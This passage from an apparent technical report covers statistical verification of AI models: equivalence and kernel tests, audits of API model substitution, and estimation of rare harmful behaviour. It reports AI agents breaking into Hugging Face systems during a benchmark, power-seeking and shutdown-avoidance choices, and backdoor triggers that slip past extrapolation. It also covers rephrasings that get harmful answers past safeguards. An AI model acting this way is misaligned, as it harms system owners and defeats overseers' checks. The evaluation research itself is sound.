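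None of this conflicts with the earlier counterexamples, because a stored list is not an invertible network, and neither is Chen and colleagues' generator, which maps many different inputs to the same output. But Bai and colleagues' main results assume that the target belongs to the same class as the generators. They read the evidence as suggesting that no invertible network can generate real images, and a panel of doctors is not an invertible network. A verifier that compares a compressed model with the original is better placed because it knows a good deal about how the two can differ, but these proofs don't cover that case.

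### Cryptographic weaknesses found by AI in 2026

The hardness assumptions might turn out to be false, and AI has recently made progress in breaking cryptography. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced on 5 December that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and don't affect the post-quantum standards, which NIST chose to withstand attacks by quantum computers. They didn't name the affected algorithms or publish their methods.

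The statement doesn't mention local pseudorandom generators. These are mainly a tool for theorists and play little part in securing internet traffic, so the announcement is not evidence that they have failed. But until the methods are public, outsiders can't rule out that similar techniques would work against these generators.

Anthropic had already released separate results on lattices, the regular grids of points behind several post-quantum standards. According to the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), the main result is a quantum algorithm for certain lattices with extra algebraic structure. Its running time grows only a little faster than a polynomial, but at the sizes in current standards it would need vastly more computation than the best earlier attacks. Anthropic reported no improved attacks using ordinary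 computers, and none on lattices without the extra structure. Ryan likewise concludes in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (2026) that the algorithms don't break lattice-based cryptography.

The lattice results don't affect the assumption in Chen and colleagues' theorem, because Goldreich's generator doesn't use lattices and the theorem's discriminators are not quantum computers. The evidence for that assumption is fairly good. Researchers have proved that several broad families of algorithms can't break Goldreich's generator, including those based on linear algebra and on systematic trial and error. But these proofs don't rule out attacks outside those families, and AI systems are now finding new kinds of attack.

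If local generators failed, the bound for small discriminators would still hold, because its proof relies on counting rather than a hardness assumption. Other pseudorandom generators might still work too. Chen and colleagues chose local ones because the output of a network that imitates an arbitrary generator can change extremely sharply with tiny changes in its input, which would make their result less convincing.

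The hardness problem would disappear entirely only if no one-way functions existed. An efficient discriminator could then separate any two sources that are far apart and can be sampled efficiently, by an equivalence that Goldwasser reports. This would greatly help verifiers who compare one model with another, but it would also make secure communication over the internet largely impossible.

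## How many samples a comparison needs

Even if some discriminator in the class can tell the model from the target, the verifier needs enough samples to detect the difference. A two-sample test compares samples from two sources to decide whether the sources differ. It usually starts from the null hypothesis that the sources are the same, and rejects this assumption only if the data are strong evidence against it.

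The false alarm rate of such a test is the probability that it reports a difference when none exists. The verifier sets this rate in advance, often at 5%. The test can also miss a real difference. Its power is the probability that it detects a real difference of a given size.

The test is a discriminator that reads a whole batch of samples and outputs 1 for "different". Its advantage is its power minus its false alarm rate, so a test with 5% power and a 5% false alarm rate is no better than guessing.

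### When a test finds no difference

Suppose the model asks a clarifying question in 17% of its answers and the target does so in 9%. With 50 answers from each and a false alarm rate of 5%, a standard test comparing the two rates has only about a 22% chance of detecting the difference.

If the test finds no difference, the verifier has learned very little, because that result occurs 95% of the time when the rates are equal and 78% of the time when they differ by these eight points. A verifier who initially thought the two cases equally likely should now give equal rates a probability of 0.95/(0.95 + 0.78), or 55%. With 500 answers from each source, the power is about 96%, and the same result raises the probability to 0.95/(0.95 + 0.04), or about 96%.

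A finding of "no significant difference" is weak evidence of sameness unless the report also gives the test's power to detect a difference of a stated size. The usual null hypothesis of no difference also gives developers an incentive to collect fewer samples, because a model is then more likely to pass.

### Putting the burden of proof on the model

An equivalence test reverses the null hypothesis by assuming that the sources differ by at least a chosen margin. The model passes only if the data rule this out, so it fails when there are too few samples.

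Suppose the model and the target both ask clarifying questions in 10% of their answers, and the verifier wants to show that their rates differ by less than two percentage points. The verifier accepts a 5% risk of passing a model that is off by the full two points, and wants a 90% chance of passing a model that matches the target's rate, as this one does. This test takes about 4,900 answers from each source. The number grows with the inverse square of the margin, so a margin of 0.1 percentage points takes about two million answers from each.

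A margin is necessary because two real sources are almost never identical. With enough samples, the usual test will reject a good model over an unimportant difference. Computer scientists call a test with a margin a tolerant test. It must pass sources whose distance from the target is below one threshold and fail those whose distance is above a higher one, but it may pass or fail those in between. Price and colleagues point out that any method of estimating the distance gives a tolerant test, because the verifier can compare the estimate with a threshold.

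Ribero, Schrab and Gretton (2026), in *Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests*, propose a relative test for cases where it's hard to choose a margin. Their example is machine unlearning, which tries to remove the influence of certain training data from a finished model. The natural target is a model retrained without those data, but even successful unlearning leaves harmless differences from it. They therefore test whether the unlearned model is closer to the retrained model or to the original. A verifier could test whether a model is closer to a trusted target or to a model known to misbehave, although it could still be far from both.

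### Many checkers at once

A verifier will usually have more than one checker. If it runs 1,000 of them, each with a false alarm rate of 5%, about 50 will report a difference even when none exists. Correcting for this is surprisingly cheap. By Hoeffding's inequality, the number of samples from each source that is enough to estimate the advantages of *M* checkers to within ε, with probability at least 1 − δ that all the estimates are that good, is

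ln(2M/δ)/ε².

For ε = 0.02 and δ = 0.05, one checker needs about 9,200 samples and a million checkers need about 44,000. The verifier has to choose all the checkers before looking at the samples, because a checker written afterwards may only detect accidental features of those samples.

For the 2^16,000,000 possible networks with a million 16-bit parameters, the same formula gives about 28 billion samples. Even with that many, the verifier would have to find the network with the largest advantage, and training might not find it.

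### Testing against every discriminator

To rule out discriminators of any size, the verifier has to bound the total variation distance. In the simplest version of this problem, identity testing, the verifier knows the target's probabilities exactly but sees only samples from the model. It has to distinguish a model that matches the target from one that is at least ε away. With *k* possible outcomes, this takes about √k/ε² samples in the worst case, and no method can do better by more than a constant factor. *Identity Testing for Stochastic Languages* (Agarwal, Singh and Thakkar, 2025) recounts the history of this result.

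The square root comes from the birthday paradox. Suppose the target is uniform over *k* outcomes and the model is uniform over half of them, but the verifier doesn't know which half. The distance between the two is ½, yet the verifier cannot tell them apart until an outcome repeats, which is likely only after about √k samples.

For strings of *n* bits, *k* is 2^*n*, so the verifier needs about 2^(*n*/2) samples, or roughly 10¹⁵ for 100 bits. Some targets require far fewer samples than this worst case, such as a panel that nearly always gives one of three answers. But most targets that write free text spread their probability over an enormous number of answers.

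Tolerance requires even more samples. Estimating the distance between two distributions over *k* outcomes takes about k/(ε² log k) samples. With a million outcomes and ε = 0.1, that is about 7 million, compared with 100,000 for identity testing, ignoring constant factors.

### How access changes the number

These numbers apply when the verifier sees only complete answers. A language model writes one token at a time, so a verifier with better access can choose any opening and ask what comes next. Price and colleagues calculate how much this helps. In their formulas, *n* is the number of tokens in the text and *K* is the largest number of different tokens that could come next at any point. *K* can be far smaller than the vocabulary, because the software often limits each choice to the 20 or so most probable tokens.

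The table takes *n* = 1,000, *K* = 20 and ε = 0.05, and leaves out constants and logarithms.

| What the verifier receives | Queries needed | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Complete answers | at least 2^(*n*/2), even with *K* = 2 | more than 10¹⁵⁰ |
| One sampled token after any chosen opening | n²K/ε² | 8 billion |
| The probabilities of all next tokens after any chosen opening | n/ε² | 400,000 |

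No method can improve on the last row by more than a constant factor. A better method might lower the 8 billion figure, since the proven minimum for that kind of access is about nK/ε², or 8 million.

Next-token probabilities help so much because they let the verifier calculate the probability of a whole text by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens. It can do this for both the model and the target, and the ratio of the two results is the likelihood ratio. The total variation distance is an average of a simple function of this ratio:

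total variation distance = average, over texts *x* written by the target, of max(0, 1 − Pr[model produces x]/Pr[target produces x]).

Direct answers are the only type of response in the earlier table that the model gives less often (80%) than the target (90%). Each direct answer from the target therefore scores 1 − 0.8/0.9, or 0.111, while refusals and clarifying questions score 0. The average score is 0.9 × 0.111 = 0.10, which equals the distance found earlier.

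The scores always lie between 0 and 1, so a few hundred texts give a good estimate of their average, no matter how many texts are possible. The verifier never needs to see the same text twice. The estimator of Price and colleagues uses 600 texts to get an error of at most 0.05 with 90% probability. At 1,000 tokens per text, this takes about 1.8 million queries, including the constants.

A verifier that receives only sampled tokens must estimate each probability by sampling the next token repeatedly, and the errors compound when it multiplies 1,000 estimates together. With *r* samples at each position, the relative variance is about K/r per position and nK/r for a text of *n* tokens. To keep the variance for the whole text bounded, the verifier needs about nK samples at each position, or n²K queries per text. In a test on artificial data, Price and colleagues needed about 600 times as many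 queries with sampled tokens as with exact probabilities to reach a typical error of 0.05.

The more efficient method therefore works only if the verifier can read the probabilities of both the tested model and the target, so the target must be a model, not a panel of people. A panel could continue openings that the verifier chose, but not billions of times. Cai, Shi and colleagues surveyed commercial services in March 2025 for *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025). OpenAI's returned probabilities for the 20 most likely tokens, while Anthropic's returned none.

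### Two engines running the same weights

Price and colleagues ran the same weights, Qwen3-0.6B, on two programs, vLLM and SGLang. Each program generated 512 stories of 500 tokens about a robot learning to paint. The total variation distance between the two output distributions was 0.586, so a discriminator with access to both programs' probabilities could identify the source of a single story about 79% of the time.

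The programs perform the same arithmetic in different orders and round the results differently. This typically changes a token's probability by a few per cent, and the changes add up over 500 tokens. About half of the distance came from stories containing a token that one program had left out of its list of 20 candidates. Lengthening the list to 100 reduced the distance to 0.45, and shortening it to five raised it to 0.86. For a coding request, the distance was 0.37. The number of stories that a program processed together also made a difference.

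Changing the software in this way is very unlikely to make a model less honest. Yet a verifier that required a total variation distance below 0.05 for whole answers would reject the same weights run on different software. If it relaxed the limit to 0.6, the transfer bound would guarantee almost nothing. For long texts, a verifier will usually do better with a smaller class of discriminators that test for harms it cares about, and a tight margin for each.

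The measurement also showed that a program's reported probabilities can be wrong. SGLang's built-in scoring function assigned zero probability to 37% of the stories that SGLang had just produced. Price and colleagues got reliable values by making each program regenerate the same stories, token by token, and recording the probabilities as it went.

### Maximum mean discrepancy

When the verifier has only samples, it needs a class of discriminators whose best member it can find. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) builds such a class from a kernel, a function that scores how similar two texts are. The functions in the class are weighted sums of similarities to particular texts, with a limit on their overall size. *Kernel Tests of Equivalence* (2026) gives the standard definition of the MMD as the distance d_F for this class, which is the largest difference in averages that any of its functions achieves.

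Nobody has to search for this largest difference, because its square has a simple formula:

MMD² = average similarity of two model answers + average similarity of two target answers − 2 × average similarity of a model answer and a target answer.

To decide whether the result is too large to be due to chance, the verifier can pool the two sets of samples, split the pool at random into two new sets and recalculate the result. It repeats this perhaps 1,000 times and reports a difference if the original result is larger than 95% of the recalculated ones. If the sources are the same, the labels "model" and "target" are arbitrary, so the false alarm rate is at most about 5% regardless of the number of samples.

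The choice of kernel determines which differences can show up at all:

- If the kernel is 1 when both answers pass a benchmark item and 0 otherwise, MMD² is the square of the difference in pass rates. No other difference has any effect.
- If the kernel multiplies the lengths of the two answers, only the average length matters. A model whose answers are either 100 or 300 words long, equally often, then matches a target that always writes 200.
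- If the kernel is 1 for identical answers and 0 otherwise, MMD² is zero only when the model and the target have exactly the same probabilities. But a few hundred long answers will rarely include two that are identical, so the test has almost no power.

A kernel that can detect every difference given enough samples may therefore be a poor choice for a small sample. Ribero and colleagues add that MMD can miss differences confined to a small region of the possible outcomes. In their experiments, no single test was always best, but combining several could detect a wide range of differences.

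### Model Equality Testing

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) uses MMD to check whether companies that sell access to published models really serve those models. A company can save money by quantizing a model (storing its weights with fewer bits). The verifier has an excellent target because it can run the published weights itself.

Gao and colleagues took 25 fragments of Wikipedia articles in five languages and requested an average of ten 50-token continuations per fragment. Their kernel counts the positions at which two continuations of the same fragment have the same token. They tried it on five models whose weights they had quantized or whose output they had watermarked with a hidden statistical pattern. The median power was 77.4% at a false alarm rate of 5%, but power was much lower when the only change was from 32-bit to 16-bit weights.

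The test also detected small amounts of extra training. After a Llama model was trained for one pass on 1,000 examples of code, the test detected the change in its Wikipedia continuations more than half the time.

With this kernel, the MMD depends only on how often each token appears at each position. Suppose a patient asks about a drug, and the target replies "safe, continue" or "dangerous, stop", each half the time. A model that replies "safe, stop" or "dangerous, continue", also each half the time, uses every word as often in the same position, so the MMD is zero even though the two never give the same answer. Quantization is unlikely to produce differences that cancel out this exactly, but a verifier worried about bad advice should choose a kernel that accounts for combinations of words.

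In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial Llama services from nine companies. They flagged a service only if it differed from both the 32-bit and 16-bit versions of the published weights. They flagged 11 of the 31, and each audit cost less than a dollar. By their measure, Perplexity's version of Llama-3 8B was about as far from the published weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different model.

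A service can be flagged without being worse. In pairwise comparisons on a coding benchmark, the MMD explained only about 39% of the variation in the accuracy gap, partly because two versions can fail the same problems in different ways.

### Substitutions the test missed

Cai and colleagues tried the same test on a smaller model with quantized weights. The test's power stayed below 20% and was usually close to the false alarm rate of 5%, no better than flagging services at random. Power therefore varied widely between kinds of change, which the median of 77.4% does not show.

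A company might send only a share *s* of requests to a cheaper model. Every discriminator's advantage on a single answer then shrinks in proportion to *s*, and the number of samples needed to detect a small difference in rates grows as 1/*s*². If the company substitutes one request in five, the test needs about 25 times as many samples as it would if the company substituted every request.

Trained classifiers performed close to chance at telling quantized models from the originals. Cai and colleagues trained four kinds of classifier on 10,000 examples from each version, and the classifiers' accuracy on single answers was between about 49% and 52%. In earlier work, similar classifiers had told unrelated models apart with about 98% accuracy. A verifier relying on these classifiers might have concluded that the quantized models were indistinguishable from the originals, but later tests have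 distinguished such pairs.

### Newer tests

*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) compares one answer per prompt from the tested service with many from the target. The test scores each answer by how high its tokens rank in the target's predictions, then finds where the service's score falls among the target's scores. If the service and the target are the same, the service's score is equally likely to take any position, from lowest to highest. Over many prompts, an uneven spread of positions indicates a difference.

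With the same number of requests to the service, this test had more power than MMD in every setting tested, including quantization, extra training and a hidden prompt that weakened the model's refusals. It works with ordinary prompts, so a dishonest company can't easily spot the audit and switch to the genuine model. However, it needs a target with readable probabilities, and it can miss a difference that leaves the scores unchanged.

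*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) removes most of the randomness from the comparison. The company and the verifier use the same seed for the random numbers that pick each token, so an honest company's tokens match the verifier's more than 98% of the time. The rest differ because of rounding. The verifier sets its tolerance for mismatches by measuring them on hardware and software it considers acceptable. With 300 tokens, the method separates 4-bit quantization from honest service almost perfectly. It can establish that a company ran a particular model correctly, but not that a different model behaves acceptably.

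Tests of exact equality also flag changes that leave the model itself untouched. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AgentProv*, kept the weights of five models fixed and changed only the system prompt, the instructions a company places before the user's request. In 15 comparisons, Model Equality Testing wrongly reported a different model ten times and the rank-based test did so eight times. In some of these cases, the only change was a system prompt of a single space.

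Their own test ignores wording and records which tool an AI agent picks when several would do the same job, such as Gmail or Outlook for sending an email. It raised one false alarm in the 15 comparisons. Using 20 kinds of task, it separated 66% of 630 pairs of different models with five samples per task, 94% with ten and all of them with 50. A preference for Gmail can identify a model but has no bearing on its alignment. To learn about conduct, a verifier could apply the same method to more serious choices, such as whether an agent asks permission before deleting files.

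*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) looks for "tells", answers that suggest a substitute model produced them. If a company substitutes a share *s* of requests, and each substituted answer contains a tell with probability *q*, then the number of requests needed to see at least one tell, with probability 1 − δ, is about

ln(1/δ)/(s·q).

In one experiment, a request with many plausible answers exposed a 4-bit version of a small Qwen model with *q* = 0.42. For *s* = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, that means about 72 requests. A request with few plausible answers gave *q* = 0.06, too close to the false alarm rate of about 0.05 to be useful. The number of requests needed grows as 1/s rather than 1/s², but only because the formula counts requests until the first tell. When genuine answers also set off the alarm 5% of the time, a single tell proves nothing, so the verifier has to compare rates again.

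## Rare behaviour that falls below the test's resolution

The sample sizes so far were mostly for detecting differences of several percentage points, but some harms matter at far lower rates. *PosteriorBench* (Xun, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) mentions an incident disclosed in July 2026, in which OpenAI models taking a cybersecurity benchmark broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An agent that did something like this once in a million runs would be a serious problem, and a comparison with ε = 0.001 would almost certainly miss it.

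### What a rare act adds to the advantage

No discriminator could tell the model that copied its target in 999 answers out of 1,000 from the target with an advantage above 0.001. In general, an act that the model commits with probability *p* and the target never commits adds at most *p* to any discriminator's advantage, because the act can change the discriminator's output only when it occurs. If the model otherwise matches the target exactly, the two are ε-indistinguishable whenever *p* is at most ε.

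This limit doesn't depend on what the act is. A spelling mistake and the theft of the model's weights have the same effect on the advantage if they are equally rare. A verifier worried about a rare catastrophe can instead look for it directly.

### Counting clean trials

The direct way to test for a rare act is to run the model many times and check each run for it. If the act has probability *p* per run, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent runs is (1 − *p*)^*n*, or about e^(−*pn*) when *p* is small. This falls to 5% when *pn* equals ln 20, or about 3. So if the true rate were above 3/*n*, all *n* runs would be clean less than 5% of the time. A verifier who sees *n* clean runs can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is at most 3/*n*.

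| Clean trials | Highest failure rate not ruled out | Failures this allows in a billion uses, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 3 million | 1 in 1 million | 1,000 |
| 3 billion | 1 in 1 billion | 1 |

When the average number of failures is one, the chance of at least one failure is 63%. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example, with a million queries a day and a one-in-a-million chance of harm from each. The probability of at least one harmful answer on any given day is also 63%, not about 1 as the paper's formula gives.

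To keep the chance of any failure in a billion uses below 5%, the failure rate has to be below about 5 in 100 billion. Showing that by counting failures takes about 58 billion trials without a failure, or 58 trials for every use.

The rule also assumes that the checker detects every failure and that the trials come from the same distribution as real use. If the checker catches only half of the failures, the bound doubles to 6/*n*. If the trials differ from real use, a program with years of clean records may still fail the first time somebody opens a maintenance mode those records never covered.

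### The argument about ultra-reliable software

Engineers faced this problem with life-critical software long before language models. Butler and Finelli (1993) argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that the standard statistical methods would require exorbitant amounts of testing. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* after considering several kinds of evidence, including testing, good engineering practice and models that extrapolate from the falling failure rate as programmers fix bugs. Combining these kinds of evidence supports a stronger claim than any one alone, but Littlewood and Strigini judged that it is still not enough to validate ultrahigh dependability.

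The strictest category of the international safety standard IEC 61508 allows a continuously running function fewer than one dangerous failure per 100 million hours. By the 3/*n* rule, showing this takes 300 million hours without a dangerous failure, or about 34,000 years. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the standard highly recommends probabilistic testing for software in this category, but also states that such testing can hardly ever demonstrate ultra-high reliability. A chatbot's developer can test faster by running millions of short conversations in parallel. This helps much less with an agent when each trial is a week of work.

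Redundancy could get round this problem if the redundant systems failed independently. Three separately written programs that each failed on one input in 10,000 would then all fail together on only one input in a trillion. Butler and Finelli objected that independence is doubtful, and that no experiment can establish it at such low failure rates. The same objection applies to a panel of AI monitors, which probably miss some of the same failures if they were trained on much the same text.

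The main reply is that testing need not be the only source of evidence. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, expect expert judgement to remain important and study how to reason from an expert's stated confidence in a claim about failure.

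Suppose that before any testing, a verifier is 95% sure that an agent can never delete a company's backups, and gives the other 5% to the possibility that it deletes them six times in a billion uses. An agent with that fault would pass 3 million trials 98% of the time, so a clean result lowers the probability of the fault only from 5% to 4.9%. The verifier can now give a billion clean uses a probability of about 95%, but had nearly all of that confidence before the first trial. A verifier who initially considered every failure rate between 0 and 1 equally likely would give a billion clean uses a probability of 0.3% after the same 3 million clean trials.

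The initial 95% might come from the design of the whole system, since nobody can read it off a language model's weights. *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture* describes this approach. An assessor usually can't know a system's true failure rate, but a suitable architecture makes it easy to calculate how much confidence the available evidence supports. For example, a company could make every deletion pass through a program that refuses to touch backups and, at 50 lines, is short enough for engineers to inspect. The chance that the agent ever deletes a backup is then at most the chance that the program is flawed or that the agent can get around it, however many times the agent runs. But this only works for harms that a simple program can recognise, which rules out most bad advice.

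### Extrapolating from the worst queries

Counting harmful answers treats all harmless answers alike, even if some queries were more likely than others to produce a harmful one. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, get more information from each query by measuring its elicitation probability, the probability that a fresh answer shows the behaviour. If the behaviour is writing one particular sentence, they can calculate this probability from the next-token probabilities. Otherwise they have to sample many answers to the same query.

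Jones and colleagues then ask how the largest elicitation probability grows with the number of queries. In extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, the largest values from many distributions follow one of only three patterns. They assume one of these, the Gumbel pattern, for the score −ln(−ln *p*), where *p* is the elicitation probability. Under this assumption, the highest scores lie on a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of the number of queries. They fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it.

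Suppose the largest elicitation probability is 10⁻⁶ among 100 queries and 10⁻⁴ among 1,000. The exponent has shrunk from 6 to 4, a factor of 1.5, and on a straight line it shrinks by the same factor with every further tenfold increase:

| Queries | Largest elicitation probability |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | about 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | about 1 in 60 |
| 1,000,000 | about 1 in 15 |

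A developer who tested 1,000 queries once each would almost certainly have seen nothing wrong.

Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the largest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, was too low 72% of the time. The gap between the methods was much larger when they forecast the share of queries that would exceed a high threshold that hardly any test query had reached. Jones and colleagues' forecasts were typically off by a factor of six or seven, while the simpler method's were off by a factor of more than 2,000.

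They also varied the system prompt and asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. Forecasts of how many system prompts would produce a misaligned choice were off by a factor of about 11 on average. Answers to multiple-choice questions may not predict what a model does when it can act.

The method assumes that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution, and the experiments never extrapolated beyond a factor of 1,000. The line is fitted to only ten points, so it also depends a good deal on which queries happened to be in the test. More fundamentally, the method works only if the worst queries in real use are more extreme versions of the worst ones in the test. If a model misbehaves only when it reads a secret phrase, its responses to queries without the phrase give no sign of the danger, and the line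 will miss it.

### Importance sampling

Another approach is to make the rare behaviour common and then correct for having done so. Suppose the model gives a certain harmful answer once in a million times, and an altered version of it does so once in ten. Among 1,000 answers from the altered version, about 100 will be harmful. Each is 100,000 times as likely under the altered version as under the original, so the verifier counts it as 1/100,000 of an answer. The estimate is 100 × 0.00001/1,000, or one in a million, from 1,000 samples instead of several million. This is importance sampling. In general, each harmful answer *x* gets the weight

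Pr[original produces x] / Pr[altered version produces x].

Angell and colleagues alter the model by steering. They record its internal activations on harmful and harmless examples, compute the average difference between the two sets, and add a multiple of it to the activations while the model writes. To keep the altered model close to the original, they blend the two models' next-token probabilities or switch to the original after the first few tokens.

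The method was tested on five small and medium-sized models with 313 harmful requests. With 1,000 samples per request, its estimates mostly agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary samples. It was also used to estimate rates of flattery and made-up facts in answers to harmless questions, and reportedly needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples overall. The method requires access to the model's weights and relies on a judge model, which can be fooled, to decide what counts as harmful.

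Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, altered the inputs instead. They studied three tiny transformers, with one, two and four layers, that always output the most probable next token, and estimated how often random input would produce a particular token. Their importance sampling method used gradients to find which input tokens made that output more likely, then sampled those tokens more often.

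Wu and Hilton allowed each method about 65,000 runs and compared its estimates with true rates between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, which they had measured with 4.3 billion runs. Importance sampling did best, but it has to find some inputs that trigger the behaviour, and that can be impossible. They give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a scrambled summary of its input. Nobody can find an input with a chosen hash, yet the probability of that hash is easy to estimate by treating the output as random.

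### Estimates without a triggering input

For such cases, Wu and Hilton propose estimating the probability from the model's activations. They split each activation into two parts, one along a direction that favours the rare token and one containing everything else. They then combine every first part with every second part, which turns 65,000 real samples into 4.3 billion artificial ones, and count how many of these would produce the token. This can give an estimate even if none of the real samples produces the token, but it assumes that the two parts are independent, which they may not be.

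Recombining activations beat plain sampling but not importance sampling. That ranking depends on how the estimates are scored. Many of the raw estimates were zero, which the scoring formula couldn't handle, so Wu and Hilton first adjusted each method's estimates with a curve fitted to the true probabilities. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that a real verifier doesn't know the true probabilities. They scored the unadjusted estimates and found that importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens, while recombining activations tended to overestimate.

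Their own method splits one very rare event into a series of more common ones. To reach a one-in-a-billion event, it takes nine steps that each have a chance of one in ten:

1. Draw a population of activations and score each by how close the rare token comes to being the model's top choice.
2. Keep the best tenth, copy them to restore the population, and move the copies around at random without letting any fall below the level just reached.
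3. Repeat until the rare token comes out on top, then multiply the fractions that survived each step.

The estimates were closer to the truth on average than those from recombined activations, but more scattered. Some were far too low because the bell-shaped curves used to approximate the real activations had the wrong tails. When Parulekar and Liu penalised underestimates heavily, the older method did better because it tends to overestimate. A verifier worried about catastrophes should often prefer overestimates to underestimates.

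Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, take similar steps using only a model's prompts and answers. They use a second model's vocabulary to turn random numbers into prompts, and move towards prompts that produce longer or more repetitive answers. With as few as 200 evaluations, they estimate the rates of extreme cases, including excessively long answers from GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The rates apply to these artificial prompts, and Eshra and colleagues warn against reading them as rates in real use. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, study whole stories written by a tiny model. They repeatedly cut a story at some point, have the model rewrite the rest, and accept or reject the new version to favour stories that are unusually hard to read. They then correct for this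 preference.

All three methods need a score that rises gradually on the way to the rare event, as length and readability can. But Xun and colleagues point out that most unwanted behaviour is all or nothing. For example, an agent either tries to hack a website or doesn't. Someone would have to design a suitable score for each behaviour, and a badly chosen one could lead the search away from the dangerous behaviour.

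### PosteriorBench

A verifier may also want to see what the rare behaviour looks like, which requires examples in the proportions the model itself would produce. Xun and colleagues built PosteriorBench to measure how well current methods supply such examples. They used Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small model, to generate 50 million short answers to each of 20 prompts, then searched the answers for seven easily recognised features, such as a swear word, a Chinese character or a mention of goblins. From these they chose 21 tasks, in which the feature appears at rates from about 1 in 10 answers to 1 in 100,000. Each method has to build a sampler that shows the feature in at least 10% of its answers, and the benchmark measures how closely those examples match the model's own answers that show the feature.

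No method produced representative examples with little compute. Writing special system prompts took little compute, but the examples remained unrepresentative, and using more compute than it takes to generate about 100,000 answers hardly helped. Steering failed the 10% threshold on nine of the 21 tasks, including every task about goblins. Training the model on real examples of the feature kept improving results as compute increased, but it took the compute of about a million answers to match the system prompts. None of the more elaborate training methods was clearly more efficient. The methods that used little compute also did poorly on two models with around 30 billion parameters.

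Xun and colleagues also used the samplers for importance sampling. With 960 answers each, the best samplers based on system prompts produced estimated rates that were off by a factor of roughly 20 to 90 on average. The trained sampler was off by a factor of about four at its largest budget. Most estimates from samplers that matched the real examples poorly were too low.

Suppose, for example, that a model misbehaves in an obvious way once in 10 million answers and in a subtle way once in 100,000. A sampler produces the obvious kind in 10% of its answers but the subtle kind in only one out of 100,000. In 99% of tests of 1,000 answers, the sampler will produce no subtle case, and the estimated rate of misbehaviour will be about one in 10 million, a hundred times too low. In the other 1%, a single subtle case will raise the estimate to about one in 1,000. Importance sampling is unbiased, so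 the estimates average out to the true rate over many tests, but a verifier who runs one test will probably be falsely reassured.

Counting how often a behaviour appears in ordinary answers works surprisingly well compared with trained samplers. The best samplers took almost 4 million answers to build. Among that many ordinary answers, a behaviour with a rate of 1 in 100,000 would appear about 40 times, enough to estimate its rate to within about 16%. Counting doesn't work for much rarer behaviour, but there are also no real examples of such behaviour to train a sampler on.

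These results don't contradict those of Angell and colleagues, who mostly studied refusals, a behaviour that steering is known to change. They also excluded from the comparison every request for which 10,000 ordinary samples had produced no harmful answer. The agreement they found therefore supports the method for rates down to about 1 in 10,000, but provides little evidence about its estimates of 1 in a billion.

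### Users who choose their inputs

Everything above assumes that prompts are drawn at random from some distribution, but real users don't choose their prompts that way. Consider two models that both fail once in a million answers on average. Model A has a one-in-a-million chance of failing on every prompt, while model B always fails on one prompt in a million and never on the rest. If a verifier draws 3 million random prompts and asks each once, the number of failures has the same distribution for both models. But someone trying to make model A fail needs about 700,000 attempts for an even chance, whatever prompts they use, while someone who knows a prompt that model B fails on needs only one attempt.

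The failure rate on a single prompt, like that on any narrow kind of case, can be at most the average failure rate divided by that prompt's share of the test distribution. If the average is one in a million, this sets no limit unless the prompt makes up more than a millionth of the distribution, and hardly any prompt longer than a few words is that common. An average failure rate, however low, therefore guarantees nothing when a user can choose the input.

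Real models show both kinds of rarity. When Angell and colleagues took only the most probable answer to each harmful request, Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6% of the requests. When they sampled 10,000 answers per request, it complied at least once with 74%. For Phi-4, the figures were 1.0% and 27.1%. Random rarity is therefore weak protection against someone who can automatically repeat a request many times.

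Changing the wording can be much faster. Angell and colleagues had another model, Grok-3, rephrase each request in 25 ways, without trying to defeat the safeguards. For a request asking for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, they estimated that Llama-3.1-8B would answer the original wording harmfully about once in 8 million times and the worst rephrasing 28% of the time. The first estimate is far too small to check and may well be too low, but a handful of ordinary samples is enough to check the second, which is the one that matters to a user trying to get a harmful answer.

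They also applied extreme value theory to a random 30% of the rephrased requests and accurately forecast the highest risk among unseen queries. But the other 70% came from the same collection, often as different wordings of the same requests. A new kind of prompt invented by an attacker would fall outside that distribution.

A verifier can search for bad prompts itself, for example by using gradients or a second model to improve on each attempt. Jones and colleagues note that such a search can turn up failures too contrived to occur in practice, and can miss others by looking in the wrong place or getting stuck. A search that finds nothing therefore shows only that one more discriminator failed to distinguish the model from the target.

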